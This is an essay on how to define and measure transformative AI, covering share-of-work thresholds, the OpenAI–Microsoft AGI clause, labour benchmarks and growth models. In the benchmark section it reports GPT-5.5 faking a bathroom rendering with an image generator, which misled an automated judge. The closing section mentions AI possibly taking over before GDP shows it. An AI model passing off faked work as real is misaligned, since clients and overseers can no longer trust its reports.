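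Benjamin Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, bases his threshold on whole jobs instead of tasks. *Economic Turing Test* describes his test, in which an employer contracts an AI agent for one or three months and then learns that it was a machine. AI passes for that job if the employer would have kept a person who did the same work. Mann counts AI as transformative once it passes for 50% of jobs, weighted by pay. A long trial is harder to pass than a list of tasks, because the agent also has to remember instructions, follow up and get along with colleagues.

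Weighting by pay makes a large difference. Suppose an economy has 20 jobs that pay $200,000 a year and 80 that pay $40,000. The well-paid jobs account for $4 million of the $7.2 million total, so AI that passes only for them has passed for 20% of jobs but 56% of pay. Critics object that this favours office work, where AI has moved fastest, while physical work may be holding the economy back. They also call the 50% cutoff arbitrary, and note that AI could be good enough for half of all jobs long before employers reorganise to use it. Mann replies that the exact cutoff matters less than whether AI is causing massive economic growth and social change. That may be right, but then the share of jobs is only a stand-in for effects that one could measure directly.

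A stricter definition requires AI to do nearly all valuable tasks at human cost or less. Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders used roughly this wording in a 2023 essay, in which they put the chance of such AI by 2043 below 1%. The cost condition excludes a system that can do everything a lawyer does but costs $10,000 an hour to run. Such a system would be a major scientific achievement, but most law firms wouldn't use it. "Nearly all" allows for a few jobs in which people insist on a human, though anyone applying the definition still has to decide how many.

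In a 2023 report on how fast AI might take off, Tom Davidson, then at Open Philanthropy, proposed measuring the time between AI that could readily do 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could readily do 100% of them, weighting each task by its economic value in 2020. His median estimate was about three years. This is the length of a transition, so it doesn't give a date after which the world is transformed, and nobody could know the actual length until AI reached 100%.

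Davidson's measure is useful for judging how long institutions would have to react. Schools and tax systems could adapt much more easily to a transition of twenty years than to one of twelve months. But the measure needs two cutoffs instead of one, and the upper one is unreliable, because a single task that is hard to automate could keep the transition going for decades after AI had taken over nearly everything else.

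| Proposal | List of work | What AI has to do | Cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gruetzemacher and colleagues | Unique tasks that people do for pay | Match a typical person | 50% |
| Mann | Jobs, weighted by pay | Satisfy an employer for one to three months | 50% |
| Allyn-Feuer and Sanders | Valuable tasks | Cost no more than a person | Nearly all |
| Davidson | Cognitive tasks, weighted by value in 2020 | Be able to do them readily | Time from 20% to 100% |

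### The job mix of 1850

Every one of these proposals needs a list of work. The list grows as people invent new tasks, as already described, but the older kinds of work on it can also shrink. Suppose that in 1850 an economy has 100 workers, 60 of them on farms. Over the following years machines take over 95% of farm work and nothing else. Three farmers can now grow the food that 60 used to grow, and the other 57 people have moved into other work, much of which didn't exist in 1850. There are at least three ways to calculate the share of work that machines have taken over:

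- Using the job mix of 1850, it is 57%, because machines do 95% of the farm work and farming was 60% of all work.
- Using today's job mix, it is about 3%, because machines do 95% of the farm work and farming now employs only three people in a hundred.
- Counting everything that people and machines do today, it is about 36%. The machines do what 57 people would otherwise do, while 100 people do the rest, and 57 divided by 157 is 0.36.

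Only the first calculation gives a result above the 50% threshold, although the machines are the same in all three. I chose round numbers, but something similar happened in the United States, where more than half of workers worked in farming in 1850 and under 2% do today.

The gap between these figures tends to widen. Work that machines take over becomes cheap and employs few people, so it nearly disappears from the current job mix, while people do all of the new work that enters it. A threshold based on the current mix may therefore never be crossed, however much work machines do. Gruetzemacher and colleagues avoid this problem by asking about tasks that people did for pay in 2018, and Davidson avoids it by using economic values from 2020.

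A fixed list makes different years comparable, but it can also mislead. In the example, machines do 57% of the work on the 1850 list while all 100 people still have jobs. That figure is of little use as a warning of mass unemployment, but it is more useful than the 3% for judging how far technology has come since 1850.

AI already seems to be changing what work people pay for. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with the freelance marketplace Upwork, finds that demand for freelance services shifts as AI use grows. Clients combine tasks in new ways, and AI-related projects have larger budgets and involve more hours. OpenAI has an interest in showing that AI creates work, but even a modest shift would soon make a fixed sample of freelance jobs out of date.

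### Every task or every occupation

Surveys of AI researchers by the research group AI Impacts show that even a cutoff of 100%, which might seem to be the same however work is weighted, depends on whether one asks about tasks or occupations. AI Impacts asks about high-level machine intelligence, which arrives when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers", and about full automation of labour, which arrives when machines could do the same for every occupation.

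| Survey | Respondents | Even odds for every task | Even odds for every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | About 2061 | About 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

The gap is strange because occupations consist of tasks, so machines that can do every task better and more cheaply should be able to do every occupation too. Gruetzemacher and colleagues note that AI Impacts worded the two questions in 2016 to be logically equivalent.

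*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) offers the explanation that full automation of labour requires economic deployment as well as capability. AI Impacts asked about machines that people *could* build and told respondents to consider feasibility, not adoption, so deployment shouldn't have affected the answers, though some respondents may have taken it into account anyway. Another possibility is that "every task" is easy to imagine in the abstract, whereas "every occupation" makes people think of surgeons and judges, and of responsibilities that don't appear on a list of tasks. Whatever the reason, researchers' forecasts about tasks are a poor guide to what they would forecast about occupations.

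The answers are also unstable. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), which reports the 2023 survey, shows that in one year the date for every task moved 13 years earlier and the date for every occupation moved 48 years earlier. Researchers were reacting to rapid progress, but one year of it hardly seems enough to justify moving an estimate by half a century. Researchers who gave the later dates probably meant "a very long time" more than a year they had calculated.

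The April 2026 review still treats the 2023 survey as the most recent large one, though much has happened in AI since. Smaller and newer exercises give earlier dates. In AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, forecasters who had also taken part the previous year gave a median of 2030 for AI that is better than humans at every cognitive task. That is 17 years before the AI Impacts date, but the two figures aren't directly comparable because people chose to enter the forecasting exercise, and its question about cognitive tasks leaves out work such as plumbing and nursing.

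### Counting roles or ranking them

All of these measures treat a role as more important only if it contains more tasks or pays more. S. M. Sohn, in the 2024 book *The Last AI of Humanity*, ranks roles by authority instead. The computer scientist Peter Denning describes the ranking in Communications of the ACM's *Three AI Futures*. It has four levels, according to what machines are in charge of:

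1. Human business roles, as with an AI assistant or copilot.
2. Machine business roles, as with an AI agent that runs a process.
3. Whole businesses, as with an AI chief executive.
4. Government, as with an AI president or congress.

Sohn expects this to end in abundance, with food, energy and services at almost no cost, and thinks it can happen without AGI. Denning finds the process plausible but fears the outcome, which he describes as the subjugation of people by uncaring machines.

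One company can rank higher on the ladder than another even though machines do far less of its work. A company with 10,000 employees that appointed an AI chief executive would reach level 3 by automating a single role. A company of the same size that automated the other 9,999 roles but kept its human chief executive would stay at level 2. Someone worried about losing control would care more about the first company, while someone worried about wages would care more about the second.

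To serve as a threshold, the ladder needs a clearer definition of "in charge". Denning argues that automation has already reached all four levels, but his examples support a weaker claim. He cites customer-service bots that allow no exceptions for level 3, and AI-generated misinformation and laws written like algorithms for level 4. People still run the companies that install the bots and the legislatures that pass the laws. The world has already entered level 4 if these examples count, but otherwise it may still be at level 2.

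Denning also observes that software for booking travel or filing expenses often moves work instead of removing it, so the service office does less and everyone else does more. This matters for measuring shares because an economist who counted only the office's tasks would record automation, even though some of the work had gone to employees in other departments or to unpaid customers.

### A contract that depended on the threshold

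For several years, a great deal of money depended on a share-of-work threshold. OpenAI's 2019 contract with Microsoft became public in 2026 as an exhibit in Musk's lawsuit against Altman. According to *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026), the contract defined AGI as a highly autonomous system that outperforms people at "most economically valuable work", which is nearly the same wording as in OpenAI's 2018 charter. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, explains that Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI.

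The word "most" in OpenAI's definition of AGI suggests a cutoff of one half, but the definition doesn't specify whether that means half of tasks, hours or wages. At first, only OpenAI could decide when it had reached AGI, and Fortune reports that Microsoft worried that OpenAI would declare it too early.

The companies reportedly added a profit threshold in 2023. Willison cites reporting by The Information that AGI would count as achieved only once OpenAI had systems able to generate the maximum profits its earliest investors could claim, about $100 billion in total. The Decoder, a technology news site, describes this as an addition to the share-of-work definition.

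Profit is easier to measure than the share of work machines do, although people could still disagree about what "able to generate" means. But profit is a poor guide to that share. The world's workers earn very roughly $60 trillion a year, so a company could make $100 billion while replacing only a tiny fraction of them. AI could also do most of the world's work while competition between AI companies kept profits low.

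In October 2025 the companies changed who would judge. An independent panel of experts would now have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. OpenAI (2025) listed what depended on the outcome:

- Microsoft's exclusive rights would last until AGI.
- OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI.
- Microsoft's rights to confidential research methods would last until the panel verified AGI or until 2030, whichever came first.
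- Microsoft's rights to models and products would last through 2032 in any case, including models that came after AGI.

A panel can make a vague threshold usable, much as a court can decide whether a driver was careless without an exact definition of carelessness. But the panel would have had to choose a date during a gradual change, with one company gaining from an early date and the other from a late one.

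The panel's verdict stopped mattering in April 2026, when Microsoft (2026) announced new terms. OpenAI's payments continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a total cap. *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft* puts them at 20% of revenue, as before. Microsoft's licence runs through 2032 but is no longer exclusive. Willison concludes that the AGI clause no longer applies. The companies replaced a threshold with dates and a sum of money, which are much easier to check.

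Just over four months later, OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, and its president, Greg Brockman, told journalists, "Welcome to the AGI era." When they asked whether this was a formal declaration, he said that AGI no longer triggered anything in a contract and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept" (Siegler, 2026, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*). Siegler thinks the term has become marketing. Brockman's remark had no contractual consequences, but a formal declaration six months earlier could have sent the question to the panel and put Microsoft's share of revenue at stake.

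Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* compares the remark with the charter's definition. Astra scored 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of realistic office tasks, and 41.4% on AutomationBench, which tests whether a model can automate a multi-step workflow. Neither score measures a share of economically valuable work.

### How AI does on paid work

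Researchers have tried to better approximate the share of work machines do by testing AI on tasks that people do for a living. Their results for 2025 and 2026 range from about 16% to over 70%, mostly because the tests use different sets of tasks and standards of success.

The higher figure comes from Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*. They collected over 60,000 evaluations from experienced workers, covering more than 6,000 tasks from the US Department of Labor's catalogue of occupations. On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, AI models succeeded roughly 60% of the time in the second quarter of 2024 and more than 70% of the time by the third quarter of 2025. If the trend continues, they expect success rates of 88% to 97% on most text-based tasks by 2030.

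These numbers favour AI because Mertens and colleagues included only text-based tasks that a language model could attempt, and the 2030 projection requires only work of "minimally sufficient" quality. Their finding about how AI improves may matter more for thresholds. They looked for "crashing waves", in which AI suddenly masters a narrow set of tasks, and found mostly "rising tides", in which it improves steadily across many tasks at once. If that continues, the share of tasks that AI can do will pass 50%, 70% and 90% without a visible jump at any of them.

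The lower figure comes from the Remote Labor Index, a set of 240 freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. The automation rate is the share of projects on which human evaluators judge the AI's work to be at least as good as what a paid professional delivered. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best rate rose from 2.5% at the benchmark's launch to 15.8% in under eight months, with the latter achieved by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Anthropic has released stronger models since then.

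This benchmark also shows why human judges still matter. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge and tuned it to match human ratings of older models, but it greatly overrated newer ones, giving GPT-5.5 a rate of 17.9% when human evaluators gave it 6.25%. In one project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake a rendering of a bathroom, and only someone who opened the underlying 3D model would have noticed. Relying on AI judges could therefore make a threshold appear to be crossed much too early.

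The automation rate does not account for cost, which several of the definitions include. The projects were worth $144,000 in total, according to The Decoder, or an average of $600 each. The Center for AI Safety allowed Fable 5 to spend up to $150 on each project. If every attempt cost $150 and 15.8% succeeded, a client would pay about $950 for each acceptable result, more than the average project was worth, and would still need someone to identify the acceptable ones. The real cost was probably lower, since $150 was a ceiling, but completing a task is a different threshold from completing it at human cost or less.

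OpenAI's GDPval covers a broader range of office work. The original 2025 version drew tasks from 44 occupations in the industries that contribute most to US output, and professionals compared AI's work with a human expert's. OpenAI now uses an internal second version with longer projects from fields such as consulting, finance and design. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, from November 2026, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scores 6.2 percentage points higher on this version than GPT-6 Astra. That is a fast gain for about two months, but outsiders can't check an internal benchmark, and a gain in points doesn't show what share of consulting or design work AI could take over.

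In *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) expect AI to become more useful as its scores on the Remote Labor Index and GDPval improve. But they argue that even high scores wouldn't show that AI could fully automate a profession, because the tasks are well defined and largely self-contained. Someone has already decided what the client needs, gathered the files and written the instructions, which is a large part of the work in many jobs. The benchmarks also leave out physical work, and they measure what AI can do under test conditions, which may differ greatly from how much work employers give it.

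The research organisation Epoch AI tried to include more of this context by testing AI on its own staff's regular tasks, such as graphic design and planning research projects. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, report that the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average in October. The score is the share of a marking scheme that the models satisfied, not the share of jobs they could do. If a report meets two thirds of its requirements, a person still has to find and fix the rest. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models in November, including the two newest, and found that none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

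## Thresholds based on economic growth

Forecasters who care mainly about how much AI increases world output often use economic growth as the threshold variable, because even a reliable count of the tasks AI can do wouldn't measure that increase. Growth covers every industry, weights each good by its price, and comes from statistics that governments already publish. Forecasters still have to choose a cutoff, and the usual ones are far above any growth rate in the current data.

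### Cutoffs and doubling times

Jones's *AI and Our Economic Future* reports that US growth has stayed near 2% a year for 150 years. World output has recently grown by about 3% a year. *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, finds that US output growth through 2025 had barely changed from its 2013–2019 pace, although firms were adding far fewer hours of work. In July 2026, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* still put US output growth around its historical average.

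The cutoffs are easier to compare as doubling times.

| Growth per year | Output doubles in | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 35 years | Long-run US growth |
| 3% | 23 years | Recent world growth |
| 10% | 7.3 years | A low cutoff for transformative growth |
| 20% | 3.8 years | Nordhaus's figure for very rapid growth |
| 30% | 2.6 years | Ten times recent world growth |
| 100% | 1 year | The faster doubling in Christiano's test |

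The 30% figure follows from a definition by the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra. According to Kokotajlo's *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds*, she thinks of transformative AI as software that would make the world economy grow ten times as fast if people used it everywhere it was profitable. This is a threshold for potential growth, so software could meet it while actual growth was still 3%, and nobody could confirm from the national accounts that it had.

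Forecasts of when growth might reach such levels differ by decades. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) contrasts the economist William Nordhaus, who put 20% growth at least a century away, with a 2025 model by Erdil and colleagues in which world growth can exceed 30% a year in 2045.

A growth cutoff also depends heavily on which economies it covers. China's economy grew by about 10% a year for three decades, mostly by adopting methods that richer countries already used. Guyana's output rose by around 60% in 2022 because the country had started pumping oil. A cutoff of 10% or even 30% therefore makes sense only for the whole world or the technologically leading countries.

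Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed a test for whether AI's "takeoff", its passage from a small influence on the world to an overwhelming one, is slow. In the version that AI Impacts uses, takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. A four-year doubling requires average growth of 19% a year, so even a slow takeoff would be extraordinarily fast by historical standards.

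*A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* objects that AI could improve gradually and still fail this test, because it might have little effect on the economy until it was nearly transformative. A reply to it works out when that would happen. Suppose people produce 100 units a year and AI, which can replace them perfectly, triples its output every year.

| Year | AI output | Total output |
|---|---|---|
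| 0 | 1.2 | 101 |
| 1 | 3.7 | 104 |
| 2 | 11 | 111 |
| 3 | 33 | 133 |
| 4 | 100 | 200 |
| 5 | 300 | 400 |

The first one-year doubling begins in year 4. Over the previous four years, output rises from 101 to 200, just short of a doubling, and a little ordinary growth in human output would make up the difference. If AI output rose tenfold a year instead, the first one-year doubling would begin when AI produced only 12.5 units, and total output would have grown by only about an eighth over the previous four years. So a four-year doubling finishes before the first one-year doubling begins only if AI output grows no faster than about threefold a year, and AI could improve smoothly at rates above or below that.

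Christiano's test is useful for comparing forecasts, but people can't use it to judge how far along a transition they are. Its result becomes final only when output doubles within a year, which may never happen.

### Nordhaus's search for early signs

Nordhaus (2021), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, looked for signs that should appear before growth takes off. He defined an economic singularity as a boundary that information technology might cross, after which growth rises ever faster. In *Failed Singularity Model*, Robin Hanson describes one of Nordhaus's simulations, in which the amount of labour is fixed, technology improves capital by 10% a year, and the elasticity of substitution between labour and information capital is 1.25, so they are substitutes. Growth accelerates even though the rate of innovation is constant, because capital's share of production gradually rises.

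That makes capital's share of income a natural measure to watch. Suppose it starts at a third, and better machines raise the effective amount of capital per worker a thousandfold. In a standard production function with an elasticity of substitution between capital and labour of 1.25, capital's share rises to about two thirds. With an elasticity of 0.8, capital and labour are complements, and capital's share falls to about 8% because workers have become scarce relative to machines. A rising capital share is therefore some evidence that machines are replacing people, although monopoly profits or high rents could also raise it.

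Nordhaus concluded that the singularity was not near. The table compares his results, as summarised in the forum discussion *Are we approaching the singularity?*, with those from the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's newer version of his tests.

| Sign of an approaching singularity | Nordhaus | Stanford, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity growth rises | No, it was slowing | No break from recent levels |
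| Capital's share of income rises | Yes, but it would take about a century to approach 100% | Strong evidence |
| Information capital becomes a larger part of all capital | Yes, but it would take over a century to dominate | Mild evidence for computing equipment, strong for software and research |
| Capital grows faster than output | No, it was slowly falling relative to output | Test dropped |

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab dropped the last test, which uses the ratio of capital to output, because automation could move the ratio in either direction. Machines might accumulate before automation raised output much, which would increase the ratio. But once machines could do nearly everything, each one would probably produce more and more, and the ratio would fall. The lab also left out Nordhaus's tests for substitution between capital and labour and for productivity gains missing from official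 statistics, since both are hard to measure regularly. It added indicators such as interest rates and electricity generation.

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab tracks twelve US indicators. On 1 July 2026, it counted two with strong evidence of transformation, four with mild evidence and six with neither. Its *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) reports strong evidence in two, mild evidence in three and neither in seven for May. The lab saw no decisive evidence in either count.

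A "strong" rating here is weaker evidence than the word implies. For each indicator, the lab uses data through 2019 to simulate how the series might have moved afterwards. A value at or above the 95th percentile of the simulations counts as strong evidence, and one between the 80th and the 95th counts as mild. Two or three of the twelve indicators should therefore be rated mild or strong by chance alone. The lab also centres its simulations on the 2010 level instead of extending the earlier trend, because it wants the persistence of a trend to count as evidence. Capital's share of income was rising long before modern AI, so its "strong" rating could come largely from the continuation of that trend. Output and productivity growth, which would have to change in any growth explosion, are both still rated neutral.

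Nordhaus's dates have a different weakness, which is that he extended slow trends forward. At half a percentage point a year, capital's share would need about a century to approach 100%. One participant in the forum discussion objects that he used a small amount of short-run data. A singularity is supposed to involve accelerating trends, so a straight-line projection will place it far away until the acceleration is well under way.

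### Growth with a finite end date

Some growth models have a special date even though they have no sudden change. Let *x* be output, starting at 1, and suppose that

dx/dt = 0.02x².

Under exponential growth, output would rise in proportion to *x*. Here it rises in proportion to *x*², perhaps because a richer economy does more research, which makes all its other work more productive. Dividing both sides by x² shows that 1/x falls by 0.02 every year. It starts at 1, so

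1/x = 1 − 0.02t, or x = 1/(1 − 0.02t).

The quantity 1/*x* reaches zero at year 50, when *x* becomes infinite. The growth rate, 0.02*x*, equals 1/(50 − *t*), or one divided by the number of years left.

| Year | Output | Growth rate at that moment |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2% |
| 25 | 2 | 4% |
| 40 | 5 | 10% |
| 45 | 10 | 20% |
| 49 | 50 | 100% |
| 50 | Infinite | Infinite |

This growth path has an end date but no identifiable onset, because output and its growth rate both double whenever the remaining time halves, in year 0 as well as in year 49. An observer in year 25 would see 4% growth and might reasonably consider the past 25 years a period of good growth.

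The choice of cutoff hardly matters in this example, however. Growth passes 10% in year 40, 20% in year 45 and 30% in year 47, so choosing a different one of these cutoffs changes the date by at most seven years. The path also counts as a slow takeoff on Christiano's test, since output doubles over four years (42 to 46) before it first doubles in a single year (48 to 49).

Small errors in estimating a single exponent can move the date of the singularity by centuries. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, give the general formula dx/dt = g·x^p, where *x* is output and *g* is its initial growth rate. If *p* is above 1, output becomes infinite after 1/((p − 1)g) years. With growth starting at 2%, that is 50 years if *p* is 2, 100 years if it is 1.5 and 500 years if it is 1.1. If *p* is exactly 1, growth is exponential and there is no singularity.

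The economist David Roodman fitted a model of this general kind to the history of world output and got a median date of 2047 for output becoming infinite. Kokotajlo calculates that this would imply transformative AI in 2037, but thinks Roodman would advise against using the projection this way. The ten-year difference comes from choosing an earlier point on the curve to count as the onset. In the equation above, growth reaches 10% ten years before output becomes infinite.

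Newer models offer possible explanations for such a curve. In *Data-Driven Automation* (2026), production generates data, data helps firms automate, and automation lets capital produce more. Output becomes infinite in finite time even if additional data has steeply diminishing returns. This result doesn't depend on Nordhaus's assumptions that machines improve at a fixed rate set outside the model and that capital and labour are substitutes. Infinite output is physically impossible, so the useful prediction of all these models is that growth will accelerate until a factor the models omit stops it.

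### How much a bottleneck can hold back

Work that only people can do is one thing that could stop it. In the law office, the lawyer who checked the contracts was the only limit on output. Most tasks are less rigid, and the elasticity of substitution makes it possible to calculate how much they limit output.

Suppose an economy has a large number of equally important tasks, all done by people, and each task gets the same amount of labour. Write *y* for the amount of a task that gets done, with *y* = 1 at the start. Output is a kind of average over the tasks:

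Y = (average of y^((s − 1)/s))^(s/(s − 1)),

where *s* is the elasticity of substitution, which is below 1 here. Now let machines do a share *b* of the tasks in unlimited amounts at no cost, while the freed workers move into the rest.

1. For the automated tasks, *y* becomes infinite. The exponent (s − 1)/s is negative, so these tasks add nothing to the average.
2. The remaining tasks make up a share 1 − b, and the same workers now do only these, so *y* rises to 1/(1 − b) for each.
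3. The average is therefore (1 − b) × (1/(1 − b))^((s − 1)/s), which simplifies to (1 − b)^(1/s).
4. Raising this to the power s/(s − 1) gives the most that output can be, compared with its old level: (1 − b)^(−1/(1 − s)).

The table shows this ceiling for two values of *s*. It also shows what happens if workers can't change tasks, in which case the exponent is only −s/(1 − s).

| Share of tasks automated | s = 0.5, workers move | s = 0.5, workers stay | s = 0.3, workers move |
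|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 times | 2 times | 2.7 times |
| 90% | 100 times | 10 times | 27 times |
| 99% | 10,000 times | 100 times | 720 times |
| 100% | No limit | No limit | No limit |

Whether workers can move to other tasks matters as much as the elasticity does. Jones and Tonetti calculate that if AI did a third of the economy's work, roughly all cognitive labour, with infinite productivity, output would rise by just under 20%. They use an elasticity of 0.3 and hold the labour in all other tasks fixed. In the simpler economy above, where freed workers move, automating a third of tasks at the same elasticity could raise output by up to 78%. Assuming that former accountants don't become nurses or electricians may be realistic for the first few years, but it is less plausible over several decades.

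The ceiling is on the level of output, so it limits how long fast growth can last but not its rate. With *s* at 0.5, an economy that went from no automation to 90% could become 100 times richer. If that took 20 years, growth would average 26% a year, above the 20% cutoff, and would then fall as the economy neared its ceiling. If it took 200 years, growth would average 2.3% a year and would meet no growth threshold. Under a growth threshold, the same technology could therefore count as transformative or not, depending on how quickly it spread.

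### Full automation as the threshold

Growiec and Prettner (2026) argue in *The Economics of p(doom)* that the threshold is full automation. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes human extinction.) They place the "threshold moment" for a technological singularity at the arrival of AI that can do every economically valuable task better than people. Until then, people and machines are complements because production needs both. Once machines can do all the essential tasks in production and research, they become substitutes for people.

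This matters for growth because an economy can turn extra output into more machines but not into more people. If production needs human work, each additional machine per person adds less output, and long-run growth requires technology that makes people more productive. If machines can do everything, an economy can grow just by building more of them. Growiec and Prettner expect growth to rise towards the pace at which computing power accumulates, which they put at 20 to 30% a year. They assume that energy and other inputs keep up, and reject a literal infinity as physically impossible.

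Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, reach a similar conclusion about growth but require only a weaker condition. Capital must substitute for labour well enough to drive growth on its own, but not perfectly. If machines also keep improving, growth accelerates. In their illustration, the number of robots doubles in the first year and triples in the second.

They also show how growth can be very fast without exploding. Suppose production needs land, which is in fixed supply and receives 5% of income, while machines account for nearly all the rest. Output then grows at 1/0.05, or 20, times the rate of technological progress, because each improvement raises output, part of which is invested in machines that raise output again. Today, with capital's share at about a third, the multiplier is about 1.5. If technology improves by 1.3% a year in both cases, growth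 rises from about 2% to 26%. Limited land rules out infinite output in this model, but growth can still pass a tenfold cutoff.

The bottleneck formula partly supports Growiec and Prettner. The ceiling on output disappears only at 100% automation, so full automation, unlike 50% or 90%, separates limited from unlimited growth. But with *s* at 0.5, the formula allows a hundredfold increase in output at 90% automation, about as much as 2% growth would produce in 230 years. Most people would call that transformative even if growth later slowed. Full automation seems to be the right threshold for growth that is never limited by a shortage of workers, but much too strict for an economic transformation.

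This threshold is also hard to observe, because the economy wouldn't have crossed it while people still did even one essential task. The Stanford lab's closest indicator measures the share of each dollar spent on electronics that goes to capital across the whole supply chain. At 100%, machines would be making machines with no paid human work anywhere in that chain. In July 2026, the lab found that this share was flat or slightly falling.

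### When wages change course

Wages can reach a threshold earlier. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) models an economy in which tasks are complements and machines take them over in order of complexity. In this model, labour stops being scarce at some level of automation below 100%. From then on, an extra worker is worth no more than an extra unit of capital.

A small example based on their equations shows why. Suppose there is one unit of labour and nine units of capital, a unit of either can do one unit of any task it is able to do, and *s* is 0.5. As long as workers do only the tasks that machines can't, output is

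Y = 1/(b²/K + (1 − b)²/L),

where *K* is capital and *L* is labour. The wage is what one more unit of labour would add to output.

| Share of tasks automated | Output | Wage |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 50% | 3.6 | 3.2 |
| 70% | 6.9 | 4.3 |
| 80% | 9.0 | 3.2 |
| 90% | 10.0 | 1.0 |
| 95% | 10.0 | 1.0 |

Automation at first raises wages, because machines make the automated tasks plentiful and the human tasks become more valuable. Later it lowers them, because workers crowd into the few remaining tasks. When machines can do 90% of tasks, the same amount of each task gets done, whether by people or machines. If machines can do more than that, some workers have to compete with them directly, and the wage equals the return on a unit of capital. In general, this turning point is b = K/(K + L), where b is the share of tasks machines can do, K is capital and L is labor. It is 90% when K is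 nine times L.

The turning point therefore rises as the economy accumulates capital. Suppose automation stays at 95% while capital grows from 9 units to 39. The turning point rises from 90% to 97.5%, labour is scarce again, and the wage recovers from 1.0 to 3.8. Korinek and Suh simulate a similar case in which AI quickly automates many jobs but leaves a long tail of difficult ones. Wages collapse, then start rising again after investment catches up. But if machines can eventually do every task, wages in their model collapse no matter how much people save, unless society reserves enough jobs for humans, such as judge and priest.

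Korinek and Suh's threshold is compatible with Growiec and Prettner's because the two concern different variables. Wages can change regime while people still do some tasks, and those remaining tasks can also limit growth. In the table, output stops rising at 90% automation because capital is fixed. A government worried about workers' incomes would therefore get no warning from a growth threshold, and a full-automation threshold would come too late. One drawback of a wage threshold is that an economy can cross it more than once.

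Overall US employment had shown nothing like this regime change by spring 2026. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab uses payroll records from 25,000 firms to compare occupations with different exposure to AI. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, employment has grown by 1.1% a year in the most exposed fifth of occupations and 2.0% in the least exposed fifth. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the most exposed occupations fell by 3.8% a year. Other researchers dispute whether AI caused the decline, and a fall in junior employment doesn't necessarily mean that labour is worth less.

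### Weak links and slow acceleration

Jones and Tonetti try to estimate when these possibilities might occur. They call bottleneck tasks "weak links". In their model, research and ordinary production both become more automated over time. Automation produces ideas, ideas improve machines, and better machines make more automation worthwhile.

One simulation of the model assumes that automation continues as it has in US private business since 1950. Growth accelerates but reaches only 2.5% by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than they would have been with constant growth. A second simulation assumes that machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. Growth passes 6% in 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. The simple formula for when income becomes infinite gives about 22 years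 from the start of this simulation in 2020, but the full model takes about 40 because the economy first has to automate its weak links.

For each set of numbers they also consider three ways automation could end. In the private-business version, growth becomes explosive if machines eventually do every task, eventually falls to about 0.5% if people keep 3% of tasks forever, and has a long-run rate of 19% if the human share shrinks towards zero without reaching it. Yet the three paths are "indistinguishable" for the next 75 years. If that is right, growth statistics can't be used to tell, within the lifetime of most people now alive, whether the economy is heading for a singularity or for stagnation.

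These results depend on uncertain measurements. Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT to estimate which tasks firms had automated in each year, a step they call "heroic". They estimate that in private business, machines have improved at a given task at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. If ChatGPT overstated the pace of automation by a factor of two, this lower bound falls to 0.1 points. The fast version starts with growth of 4.2% in 2020, about twice what the United States has had since. It therefore describes what computer-like progress could do, not the path the economy has followed.

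Critics argue that the model leaves out what is new about AI. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) points out that ideas in the model improve all tasks together, whereas companies would have strong reasons to aim research at the bottleneck task. The model also doesn't separate ideas about AI from other ideas, so it can't represent AI that improves itself faster than the rest of the economy, and it has no digital workers whose numbers could grow with investment. *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) predicts growth of at least 30% by 2040, compared with 13% in what it takes to be Jones and Tonetti's fastest scenario, mainly because it predicts earlier automation than they do.

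The criticism about bottlenecks seems the strongest, because the ceiling rises steeply near full automation. With *s* at 0.5, going from 90% to 99% of tasks automated multiplies the ceiling by 100. Research focused on the last tenth of tasks could therefore matter more than everything before it. But those tasks may remain because they are hard to automate or because people want a human to do them, and more research wouldn't remove that preference.

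### Whether GDP registers the change too late

Kokotajlo, a forecaster who now leads the AI Futures Project, thinks gross domestic product (GDP) is overrated as a measure of AI progress. He argues that AI might take over before growth accelerates. People care about forecasts of transformative AI partly because they want to know how long they have to prevent a disaster, and GDP could reach a threshold only after the last chance to do so.

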